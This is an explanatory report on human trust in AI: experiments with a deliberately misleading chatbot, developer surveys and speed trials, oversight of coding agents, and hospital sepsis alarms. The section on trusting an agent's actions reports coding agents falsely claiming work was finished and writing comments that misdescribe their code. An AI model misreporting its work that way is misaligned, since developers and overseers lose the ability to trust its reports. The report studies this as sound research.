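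In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since retired. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

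In the third experiment, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some students, and in none of them with others. In the fifth conversation, it always argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly with great confidence. The table shows the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
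|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the answers relied far more on the more accurate model. Among the other students, the ten-point gap in reliance was within the range of chance, so four conversations with a model that was always wrong had no detectable effect on how much they relied on it.

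The 67% figure is also worrying because these students had good reason to trust the model, and that trust made them easier to mislead about something they already knew. Trust that matches a system's average accuracy does not help a user recognise when a particular answer is wrong.

Reliance was high from the beginning. In the first experiment, where 123 students learned the answers, the share persuaded by the model that was always right rose from 80% in the first conversation to 95% in the fourth. For the model that was always wrong, it fell from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, where 128 students did not learn the answers, reliance showed no clear trend. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these models and lose it when they see evidence of errors. This matches the pattern for chatbots in Glikson and Woolley's review.

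Students' opinions also didn't match their behaviour. In the second experiment, they said that the model that was always wrong made more mistakes than the one that was always right. But on the last question they followed the wrong model 89% of the time and the right one 90%. A developer who only surveyed these students might have wrongly concluded that they were suitably sceptical.

These results are hard to reconcile fully with algorithm aversion. Dietvorst's participants made a single choice that applied to all their remaining forecasts, and they could not discuss the forecasts with the statistical model. Jones's students could decide question by question, after a conversation. In the third experiment, the model persuaded 42% of students when it discussed the last question with them, and 17% when it only displayed an answer. In a fourth experiment, people relied on language models more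 than on human advisers (83% versus 65%). Attitudes to AI may also have changed in the decade between the studies. The designs differ in too many ways to show which of these factors matters most.

All five conversations took place in one sitting, so the experiments can't show what months of use would do. The participants were students, and the model was following instructions to mislead some of them. A person who uses a chatbot every day will usually get better advice than the misled students did, and will sometimes find out about a mistake in other ways.

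Even so, the loan officer is more like the students who never learned the answers, because she waits so long for results. Officers can get some of the missing feedback from the tests on old loan records described earlier, if they assess the applications themselves and then learn how those loans turned out.

### When an update makes experience out of date

A bank that judges a product by its whole record can be slow to notice a bad update, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 loans. Guo and Yang's formula has the same weakness because it gives old results full weight. They acknowledge that it assumes the system's ability stays constant.

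Suppose the officer who began with eight successes and two failures has seen 200 outputs from the old model, 190 of them correct. Her α is now 198 and her β is 12, so her trust is 198/210, or 0.94. If the new model gets only 40 of its first 50 outputs right, her trust is still 238/260, or 0.92.

She would do better to divide both numbers by ten on the day of the update. Her trust would stay at 0.94, since she has no evidence yet that the new model is worse, but new outputs would change it much more. After the same 50 outputs, it would fall to 59.8/71, or 0.84.

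How much a bank should rely on its experience with the old model depends on how different the new one is. The bank can measure this by running both versions on the same applicants, without waiting for any loans to be repaid. If the two give the same yes-or-no recommendation for 97% of applicants, the share of correct recommendations can have changed by at most three percentage points. The bank should still check who the other 3% are. If they are all self-employed, and a third of applicants are self-employed, the update has changed the recommendation for 9% of that group.

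Updates can also make distrust outdated. An officer who stopped using a product because it misjudged self-employed applicants has no reason to notice when the supplier fixes the fault.

### Checking a system while it runs

*From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Fettke and Reisig, 2026) uses the term "continuous trust" differently, to mean that outsiders can check whether a system keeps to its rules throughout its operation. Proving beforehand that the software is correct is not enough, because the people who work with it may make mistakes or cheat, and machines may break down.

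One example is the refund department of a shop. Only certain employees may decide claims about a given article, and nobody may decide their own claim. A claim may pass to a different employee at most once, and every claim must end in approval or rejection. The department sends a record of each step as it happens to outside observers, who compare the records with a formal model of all permitted sequences of steps. If an employee decides his own claim, the record matches no permitted sequence, and an observer can object immediately.

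This kind of continuous trust is a way of producing evidence, while Siau and Wang describe a state of mind. Either can exist without the other. A loan officer may grow to trust a product over several years even though nobody checks it, and an inspector may check every step of a system she distrusts.

The method depends on honest records. If Bob enters a colleague's name in place of his own, the observers will see nothing wrong. Fettke and Reisig recognise that records can differ from what happened, but they assume in their example that the records are correct. Observers must also be able to check the rules in time. Nobody can show on a given day that a claim will never be decided, because it might be decided tomorrow, so the shop would need to add a deadline. The rule that a bank should lend only to people who will repay is even harder to check, because observers find out years later whether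 the borrowers repaid.

Other rules for a lending product would be easy to check, such as requiring an officer to review every self-employed applicant and allowing only an approved version of the AI model to make recommendations. An auditor who received the version number with each recommendation would notice an unannounced update at the new version's first recommendation, while the officer might take years to notice it from repayments.

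## Use with conditional trust: software developers and AI coding tools

Programmers are better placed than most people to decide how far to trust AI, because they can often run a piece of code and see within minutes whether it works. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a recommendation was right. Programmers build AI into products and use it to write those products, and researchers have surveyed, timed and observed them at length.

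Many software developers use AI every day but say they don't trust it. Much of this use reflects conditional trust, a willingness to depend on AI only in some circumstances, such as when its output is easy to check or a mistake would do little harm.

### Use rose while trust fell

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has asked developers about AI in its yearly survey since 2023. From 2023 to 2025, it asked how far they trusted the accuracy of AI tools. In 2023, 42% trusted it (Stack Overflow, *Annual Developer Survey Finds 77% of Developers Favorable of AI Tools*, 2023) and 27% distrusted it (Wright, *Developers*, 2023). The figures changed little in 2024 (Stack Overflow, *2024 Developer Survey*, 2024). In 2025, trust fell to 33% and distrust rose to 46% (quoted in ADTmag, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026). Meanwhile, use almost doubled (Stack Overflow,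 *A look back before we look forward*, 2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% |
| Trust their accuracy | 42% | 43% | 33% |
| Neither trust nor distrust it | 31% | 27% | about 21% |
| Distrust it | 27% | 31% | 46% |

Some of the change may come from who answered. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question, close to the number who said they already used AI tools, so Stack Overflow apparently asked only users. In 2023 it also counted people who planned to use them. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) adds that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Programmers who still visit Stack Overflow, where people answer the questions, may trust AI less than those who have stopped.

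Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells access to knowledge written by people. In its release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), the chief executive followed the figures on distrust with a case for "a trusted human intelligence layer". The same release reports that trust varies by country, from 56% in India to 22% in Germany.

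Developers' main complaint in 2025 was about code that is "almost right, but not quite", according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). Such code causes more trouble than obviously wrong code, which a programmer can delete at once.

### Why the jump to 87% is not sound

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier, but Stack Overflow had changed the question. The 14,304 people who answered in 2026 chose the statement that best matched their view, whereas the previous year's respondents rated their trust in AI's accuracy.

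| Statement, in short | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I don't use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% is the total for the four statements that begin "I trust it". A developer who thinks AI code is often wrong and tests all of it might have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026. Her opinion would be the same, but Stack Overflow's comparison would count her as having gained trust. The 2026 survey also had no neutral answer, unlike the 2025 survey.

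Someone could use the same table to argue that trust had collapsed, but that comparison would be no better than Stack Overflow's. Only 6.6% trust AI for many tasks including important decisions, and adding those who trust it for many less important tasks brings the total to 23%, compared with 33% in 2025. The 31% is also doubtful, because the published figure for 2025 was 33%.

Stack Overflow made much smaller changes to its question about general attitudes to AI. About 60% of respondents were favourable in 2025 and 62% in 2026, so there is little reason to think that trust nearly tripled.

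It is also debatable whether the largest group trusts AI at all, since trust involves accepting some vulnerability. A developer who could check every consequence of a piece of code could rely on her own check instead of trusting the AI. In practice she checks some of the code and hopes the rest is fine, so she still needs some trust.

### What easy checking is worth

A simplified calculation shows why ease of checking matters so much. Suppose a developer needs *t* minutes to write a function by hand, and an AI tool produces a good one with probability *p*. Prompting the tool and checking the result take *c* minutes. If the result is bad, she throws it away and writes the function herself. Her average time with the tool is

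*c* + (1 − *p*)*t*

which is less than *t* whenever *c* < *pt*. If the function takes 30 minutes by hand and the tool is right 80% of the time, the tool saves time as long as prompting and checking take less than 24 minutes. If they take five minutes, her average falls from 30 minutes to 11. She can gain a great deal from a tool that she expects to fail one time in five.

This assumes that she notices every bad result. If she misses half of them, and each one she misses takes three hours to fix later, her average rises to 5 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 180 = 26 minutes, and most of the gain disappears. If each takes ten hours, the average is 68 minutes, more than twice as long as writing the function by hand. So she could sensibly use the tool for a prototype but not for a payment system. "Almost right" code raises the average because it takes longer to check and its faults are easier to miss.

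Developers' habits roughly fit a pattern of conditional trust. Among those who develop with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know and 61% to find and fix bugs, but only 20% to deploy, run or repair live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Distrust may not be the only reason for the 20% figure, since some employers probably forbid AI on live systems.

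### METR's trials of developers' speed

Developers can be careful about AI-generated code and still misjudge how much the tool helps them. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

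The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

These developers trusted the code selectively. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they kept. In the calculation above, a tool that is right in 44% of cases saves time only if prompting and checking take less than 44% of the time needed to write the code by hand. People who know a project well write code quickly, which leaves little time for prompting and checking, and the slowdown was indeed larger on the tasks that developers knew best.

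The developers misjudged time, and experience did not correct them. They predicted quite well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But each developer did each task only once, so nobody could compare how long the same task took with and without AI. The Beta model relies on a running count of successes and failures, so it doesn't help developers who can't tell which is which.

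The first trial's result is now out of date because the tools have changed. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks AI probably was making developers faster by then, but it regards these estimates of the speedup as unreliable and probably too low.

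The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

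A developer who refuses to work without a tool relies on it, but the first trial shows that people can be wrong about how much a tool helps them. They may be better at judging which tasks it helps with most. TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

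Self-reports give much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April. At the median, they said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason is that people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building unneeded dashboards. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its staff saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on tasks done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and called this a soft upper bound on the real benefit. Coding tools probably now speed up some experts they used to slow down, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

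### How trust varies with the task and the person

Developers' familiarity with a task affects how they use AI suggestions. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes developers who treat suggestions as drafts and keep revising them. When they know a kind of task but are not fluent in it, they look for outside confirmation before trusting an answer.

Less experienced programmers may trust AI more than they should. In 2024, 49% of people learning to code trusted its accuracy, compared with 42% of professionals, although learners' trust fell to 37% the next year. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest gains in productivity and the most trouble reviewing AI's code. This is worrying because developers who can't find the faults in AI's code will think it has fewer than it does.

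Developers with more experience of AI seem to trust it more. In an early 2026 survey by Stack Overflow (2026), 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Neither comparison shows that use builds trust, since developers who distrust the tools may use them less.

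Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, AI tools that carry out many steps of a job on their own. About half gave agents high autonomy in testing (53%) and documentation (51%), compared with 34% in planning. But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between the 11 kinds of activity explained only 2.1%.

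The task categories are broad, so this pattern is not necessarily poor calibration, even though trust should follow the task. "Testing" covers both games and heart monitors, and a developer who works on heart monitors has good reason to give an agent less freedom in everything. Neither explanation accounts for about 70% of the variation, some of which may reflect sensible differences between individual jobs.

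Developers may not check AI output the way they say they do. Nearly half say they trust AI when they can easily verify its output, but *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on AI more when checking takes more effort. A developer who sincerely intends to rely on AI only when its output is easy to verify might still accept an agent's changes to 40 files late on a Friday without fully checking them.

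### Trusting an agent's actions

An agent can also run commands, read files and install software while it works. Reviewing the finished code won't reveal that the agent deleted a database or read a password. Developers therefore have to decide whether to trust what an agent does as well as what it writes. Many more now face this decision, since the share using agents rose from 31% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller one in April 2026.

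Wu and colleagues found that developers who carefully reviewed the code agents wrote were often less careful about the actions agents took. About half of the respondents (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

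Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

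Quick approval can be reasonable when an agent works in a disposable copy of a project, without internet access or passwords, because it can do little damage there. But developers who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards. The data are self-reported, and the researchers had to discard 380 of 583 submissions, so the figures are better evidence of the mismatch between granting autonomy and using safeguards than of how common either is.

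The evidence a developer needs also depends on what happens to the code next. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small fix for a failing test. A developer who reads the fix before accepting it mainly needs it to be correct and to suit the surrounding code, and she has a chance to catch mistakes. If an agent adds the fix without review, she also needs to know how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone would notice it. When several agents work in sequence, a wrong assumption in the first agent's design can pass into the code and then into the tests.

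Nobody can read everything that agents produce, and 69% of Wu's respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers instead inspect selected evidence, such as the main decisions, the assumptions behind them and the agent's uncertainties. This would save time but would make developers dependent on whoever or whatever selects the evidence.

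The evidence that code works often comes from the agent that wrote it. In Wu's survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a programmer who relied on a comment describing something the code did not do. If the same AI writes both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can produce faulty code and a test that the code passes. Better evidence comes from outside the agent, such as a test the developer wrote beforehand or a log the agent can't edit.

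### Defective tools or sensible checking

Low stated trust could mean that coding tools are defective. Developers complain about almost-right code, and METR's first group rejected more than half of what they received. It could also mean that developers are behaving sensibly, since programmers routinely review code even by colleagues they respect. Both can be true. Suppliers should fix defects in their tools, but if developers are checking sensibly, persuading them to check less may make their software worse.

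Whether a check is sensible depends on more than the tool's accuracy. If a fraction *f* of outputs is faulty, a check catches a fraction *k* of the faults, and each fault costs *L* minutes when nobody catches it, then a check that takes *c* minutes pays if

*fkL* > *c*.

If a missed fault causes three hours of extra work, as it might in prototype code, a five-minute check that catches 80% of faults saves time overall when more than about 3.5% of outputs are faulty. If a missed fault causes 30 hours of extra work, as it might in a live system, the threshold is about 0.35%. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, a developer working on a prototype would therefore waste time on the check, while a colleague working on a live system should do it. Her decision to check is not evidence that the tool is bad, because it also depends on how much work a missed fault would cause.

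The available records of errors can't settle the matter. The publisher O'Reilly cites data on 28 million workflows from CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests. Activity was up 59%, but only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. This suggests that the code got worse, but a failed build also means that a check caught a fault.

Faults that reach live systems are more informative. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per code change and bugs per developer grew several times faster than individual output. Higher output alone could raise the number of bugs per developer, but it shouldn't raise the number of incidents per change. But these totals don't show whether AI wrote the faulty code or whether anyone had reviewed it.

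Sensible checking so far explains developers' caution about AI-written code fairly well, but not why so many careful reviewers approve agents' actions without looking closely. Perhaps they check what is easy to check, and a list of changed lines is easier to judge than a command whose effects they can't see.

To find out, researchers would need to record, for each change or action, whether a person or an AI produced it, how much the developer trusted it beforehand, how long she spent checking it, what she found, and what went wrong over the next six months. Independent reviewers would also have to examine a random sample in full, including changes that developers had accepted without reading, because faults that nobody looked for would otherwise go uncounted.

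Suppose such a study finds 100 faulty changes among 1,000, and the developers closely checked half of the 1,000. Checking half at random would have covered about 50 of the faulty changes. If the developers' checks covered 90, they knew where to look and their distrust was useful, but if the checks covered only 30, they distrusted the wrong changes. Researchers could also use the same records to compare how many faults AI's changes and people's changes of similar difficulty contained, which is the best test of whether the tools cause the faults.

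Researchers could then apply Jacovi and Miller's test by giving consenting developers either a better or a worse model, without saying which, and seeing whether they checked the worse model's work more.

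## Local proof: two hospital alarms for sepsis

A programmer who doubts AI-written code can often check it by running it. Similarly, a hospital considering an AI alarm can test it on its own patients, though this takes months. Such a test can give the hospital local proof, which is evidence that a system works where it will be used. Results from elsewhere are a weaker guide because another hospital may treat different patients, keep its records differently or have more nurses to answer the alerts.

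Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. It is hard to build an alarm for because doctors need to treat it early but have no single agreed way to diagnose it. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which experts from across the United States often disagreed about whether a patient had sepsis. An alarm's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on which definition of sepsis the testers choose.

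Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built an alarm called Sepsis Watch for its own use, so it was both developer and deployer. Hundreds of other American hospitals installed an alarm from Epic Systems, the company that supplies their electronic health records.

### What Duke did before launch

An earlier alarm at Duke had overwhelmed the staff without helping patients. For some patients it popped up more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. Before trying again, doctors, nurses and data scientists looked into what was going wrong and found that patients often received some of the recommended treatments but missed the follow-up steps due after three and six hours (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*). The team therefore designed Sepsis Watch to track treatment as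 well as predict sepsis. They started with the emergency department because 55% of the hospital's sepsis cases appeared within 12 hours of arrival there.

The team trained the model on Duke's own records. Every hour, the model estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours, but clinicians can't see the reasons for a score. The clinical leaders accepted this in return for a higher share of correct alerts, because the recommended treatment is much the same whatever the cause.

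The alerts go to rapid response nurses, who normally deal with emergencies throughout the hospital. A tablet shows the nurse which patients are at high risk of sepsis and which already meet the criteria for it. The nurse checks the patient's record and phones the emergency doctor, who alone decides whether to treat. If the doctor decides to treat, the nurse follows the patient until staff have completed every step.

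For three months before launch, the team ran a silent trial, in which the system processed live data but the staff treating patients did not see its alerts. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, with instructions to contact a patient's doctors if the patient needed immediate help. The trial also let the team fix mismatches between old and current data formats, which a test on old records alone would have missed.

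The team based the alert threshold partly on how much work one nurse could do, and settled on a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour. At that threshold, only 20% of the patients the model flagged as high-risk went on to develop sepsis. A nurse who knows this will not conclude that the system is broken after three false alarms in a row, because any three alerts should all be false about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

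The team summarised the evidence for staff on one page, modelled on a medicine label. The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Sepsis Watch's AUROC was 0.88 on old records kept out of training and 0.94 on emergency visits from March to August 2018. The team listed the results of live use as still to come. It also warned against using the model in intensive care, and advised hospitals to stop using it if staff raised concerns or its performance got worse.

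The nurses and emergency doctors had rarely worked together, so in the last four weeks the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between them. The clinicians who had helped design Sepsis Watch recommended it to their colleagues, while the statisticians stayed in the background. The team called Sepsis Watch a "tool" and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its presentations. Avoiding the term may have stopped doctors from reacting to it instead of the alarm, but it also removed a reason to ask how the alarm worked.

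Finally, the team registered a clinical trial in advance, set targets and discussed switching the system off if it did not improve care. Duke estimated that all this took about 8,000 hours of staff time, roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the students and trainees who helped.

### What changed after launch

Sepsis Watch went live at noon on 5 November 2018. Its first user was a nurse who had helped design it. A committee of doctors, nurses and managers received weekly figures and approved changes. One change let nurses phone the patient's own nurse instead of passing messages through a charge nurse.

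The nurses also had to work out how to tell doctors they had never met that a computer had flagged their patients as at risk of sepsis. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, treat this as repair work, because the new system had disrupted how people at the hospital normally dealt with one another. Nurses learned to avoid calling at shift changes and to cover several patients in one call. Before calling, they also read the patient's record, and they mentioned something from it so the doctor would know they had looked.

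Care seems to have improved. A Duke manager told a conference in 2019 that the hospital gave all the recommended treatments to an average of 28% of sepsis patients from 2016 until shortly before the launch, and to 63% over the next two quarters, according to Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*. HIMSS, a health technology organisation that assesses hospitals' use of electronic records, credits the programme with a 31% fall in sepsis mortality.

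Neither figure shows what the model itself achieved. Duke had no control group, partly because it feared that the specially trained nurses would also change how they treated patients in such a group. A nurse who phones to ask whether a patient has had antibiotics will probably get more patients treated on time even if the model is poor. The baseline, an average going back to 2016, also exaggerates the alarm's effect if care was improving before the launch in November 2018. Between March and August 2018, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis already received proper care by a narrower measure, which covered three treatments and tests due within three hours.

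A fall in mortality can also mislead if an alarm changes who counts as having sepsis. Suppose a hospital diagnoses sepsis in 100 patients and nine of them die. With the alarm, it also diagnoses 45 patients with mild cases who would have recovered anyway. The death rate falls from 9% to 6.2%, a drop of 31%, although the alarm has saved nobody. There is no evidence that this happened at Duke, but a before-and-after percentage can't rule it out.

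Readers can easily overrate the evidence. The 2020 paper by Sendak and colleagues contained only figures from before Sepsis Watch launched and left the results for later. A 2025 review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, presented two of those figures as improvements due to Sepsis Watch. A buyer who relied on the review would think Duke had published results that the paper doesn't contain.

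### What Michigan found when it tested Epic's alarm

Epic based its first model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports. Epic's information sheet gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model at their own hospital and in 2021 reported an AUROC of 0.63, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

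The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), which supported the research, reports the results in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. The test covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The alarm missed 1,709 of these sepsis cases (67%), although it went off for 18% of patients. Only 843 of the roughly 6,900 stays with an alert involved sepsis, so about 88% of the alerts were false.

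Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic could have reported its figures honestly and still misled a hospital that wanted to know whether its doctors would learn anything new from the alarm.

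Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients. It said that doctors and ward nurses would need a higher one, and that each hospital had to tune the system before using it. Jercich reports this reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* and notes that the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. The choice of threshold partly explains the number of false alarms, but it doesn't affect the AUROC, which takes all thresholds into account. A higher threshold would also have made the alarm miss even more cases.

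Both sides also cited the study's finding that the alarm had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Epic pointed out that doctors might otherwise have missed these patients. The researchers noted that they were only 7% of all the patients with sepsis, and that doctors would have had to look into about 38 hospital stays with alerts to find each one. That might be worth doing because sepsis is so dangerous, but only if doctors kept paying attention through that many alerts.

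Later work at Michigan supported the suspicion that the model's predictions partly reflected doctors' own judgment. In a study of 77,000 adults in hospital, the model looked accurate when researchers included predictions it had made after patients received tests or treatment for sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that clinicians already suspected sepsis by then.

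The model's performance also varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUROC in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Hospitals with very sick patients, where an alarm would be most useful, would therefore have had the least reason to trust this one.

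### Epic's second version

In 2022 Epic replaced the model and began recommending that hospitals train the new version on their own data before using it with patients, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. It also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. But Sepsis-3 came out in 2016 and Epic released that model in 2018, so Epic had time to check the model against the definition before releasing it.

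The new version is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. It did almost as well when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found.

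Most alerts are still false, and the share differs between hospitals. If an alarm catches a fraction *s* of the patients who develop sepsis and flags a fraction *f* of those who don't, and a fraction *q* of all patients develop it, Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are correct as

*sq* / (*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*)).

At Michigan, 4.1% of the patients in the test developed sepsis. With its threshold set to catch 60% of those cases, the alarm also flagged 17% of patients without sepsis, so 13% of its alerts were correct. At the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland, only 1.8% of patients developed sepsis. With the same detection and false alarm rates as at Michigan, 6% of alerts there would have been correct. The actual figure was about 20%, because the alarm flagged only 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis. Neither hospital could have worked out its own share of correct alerts from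 the other's.

The hospitals also could not have used each other's alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set its at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold might have missed many patients whom the model had ranked correctly.

Even the 60% somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the alarm caught. The new version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the alarm caught about 42% of the total (0.6 × 0.7).

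Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model locally and plan how to handle false alarms. All four hospital systems had first trained the model on their own patients, so the results don't show how it performs without that step. The study also didn't measure whether the alarm saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

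### Whether the comparison is fair

The figures don't fully support the lesson people could easily draw from the two cases, that a hospital that involves its staff succeeds and a company that sells the same product to everyone fails.

| Alarm and testers | Patients | AUROC | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch, tested by its developers at Duke | Emergency department | 0.94 | 20% |
| Epic's first version, tested at Michigan | Hospital inpatients | 0.63 | 12% |
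| Epic's first version, tested at four health systems | Emergency and inpatients | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Epic's second version, tested at the same four | Emergency and inpatients | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |

Duke's figures come from the people who built the system and cover only the emergency department. Sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital is probably easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward, which would have favored Duke's alarm. The testers also used different definitions of sepsis and different thresholds. Sepsis Watch has since been tested in four emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health, and Wong and colleagues write that the results reported for Sepsis Watch are generally better than those for Epic's second version. Duke's model was therefore probably better than Epic's first one, but the gap may not have been as large as 0.94 against 0.63.

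Some of both models' accuracy may also come from what doctors have already done. Sepsis Watch's inputs include whether staff have given antibiotics or measured blood lactate, a sign of sepsis, and including such actions improved its performance in development. One emergency doctor at Duke noticed that whenever he ordered blood cultures, he got a call from Sepsis Watch about an hour later. Researchers would have to exclude predictions made after such orders, as they did at Michigan, to find out how much the model adds.

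The two systems raised similar numbers of alerts. At Michigan, Epic's first alarm flagged about 22 new stays a day. At Duke, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another seven were at high risk, for a total of 21. But at Duke a nurse reviewed every case before anyone contacted a doctor. Epic said its low threshold would suit a similar use. Nurse review could have kept many of the first Epic model's false alarms from reaching doctors, though the model would still have missed the same cases.

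Duke differed from a typical Epic customer in at least three ways: its model was trained on its own patients, a team of nurses handled the alerts, and staff had helped with the design. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. The four health systems that replaced Epic's first version with its second offer a cleaner comparison, because they switched the model and kept the same procedures. Researchers could have seen whether trust rose with accuracy by questioning clinicians before and after the switch, but the study measured only the models.

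### What clinicians' trust followed

Clinicians seem to have stopped paying attention to Epic's first alarm because of their experience with it. It sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. This fits the idea that trust follows accuracy, though people can also ignore an accurate alarm if it interrupts them often enough.

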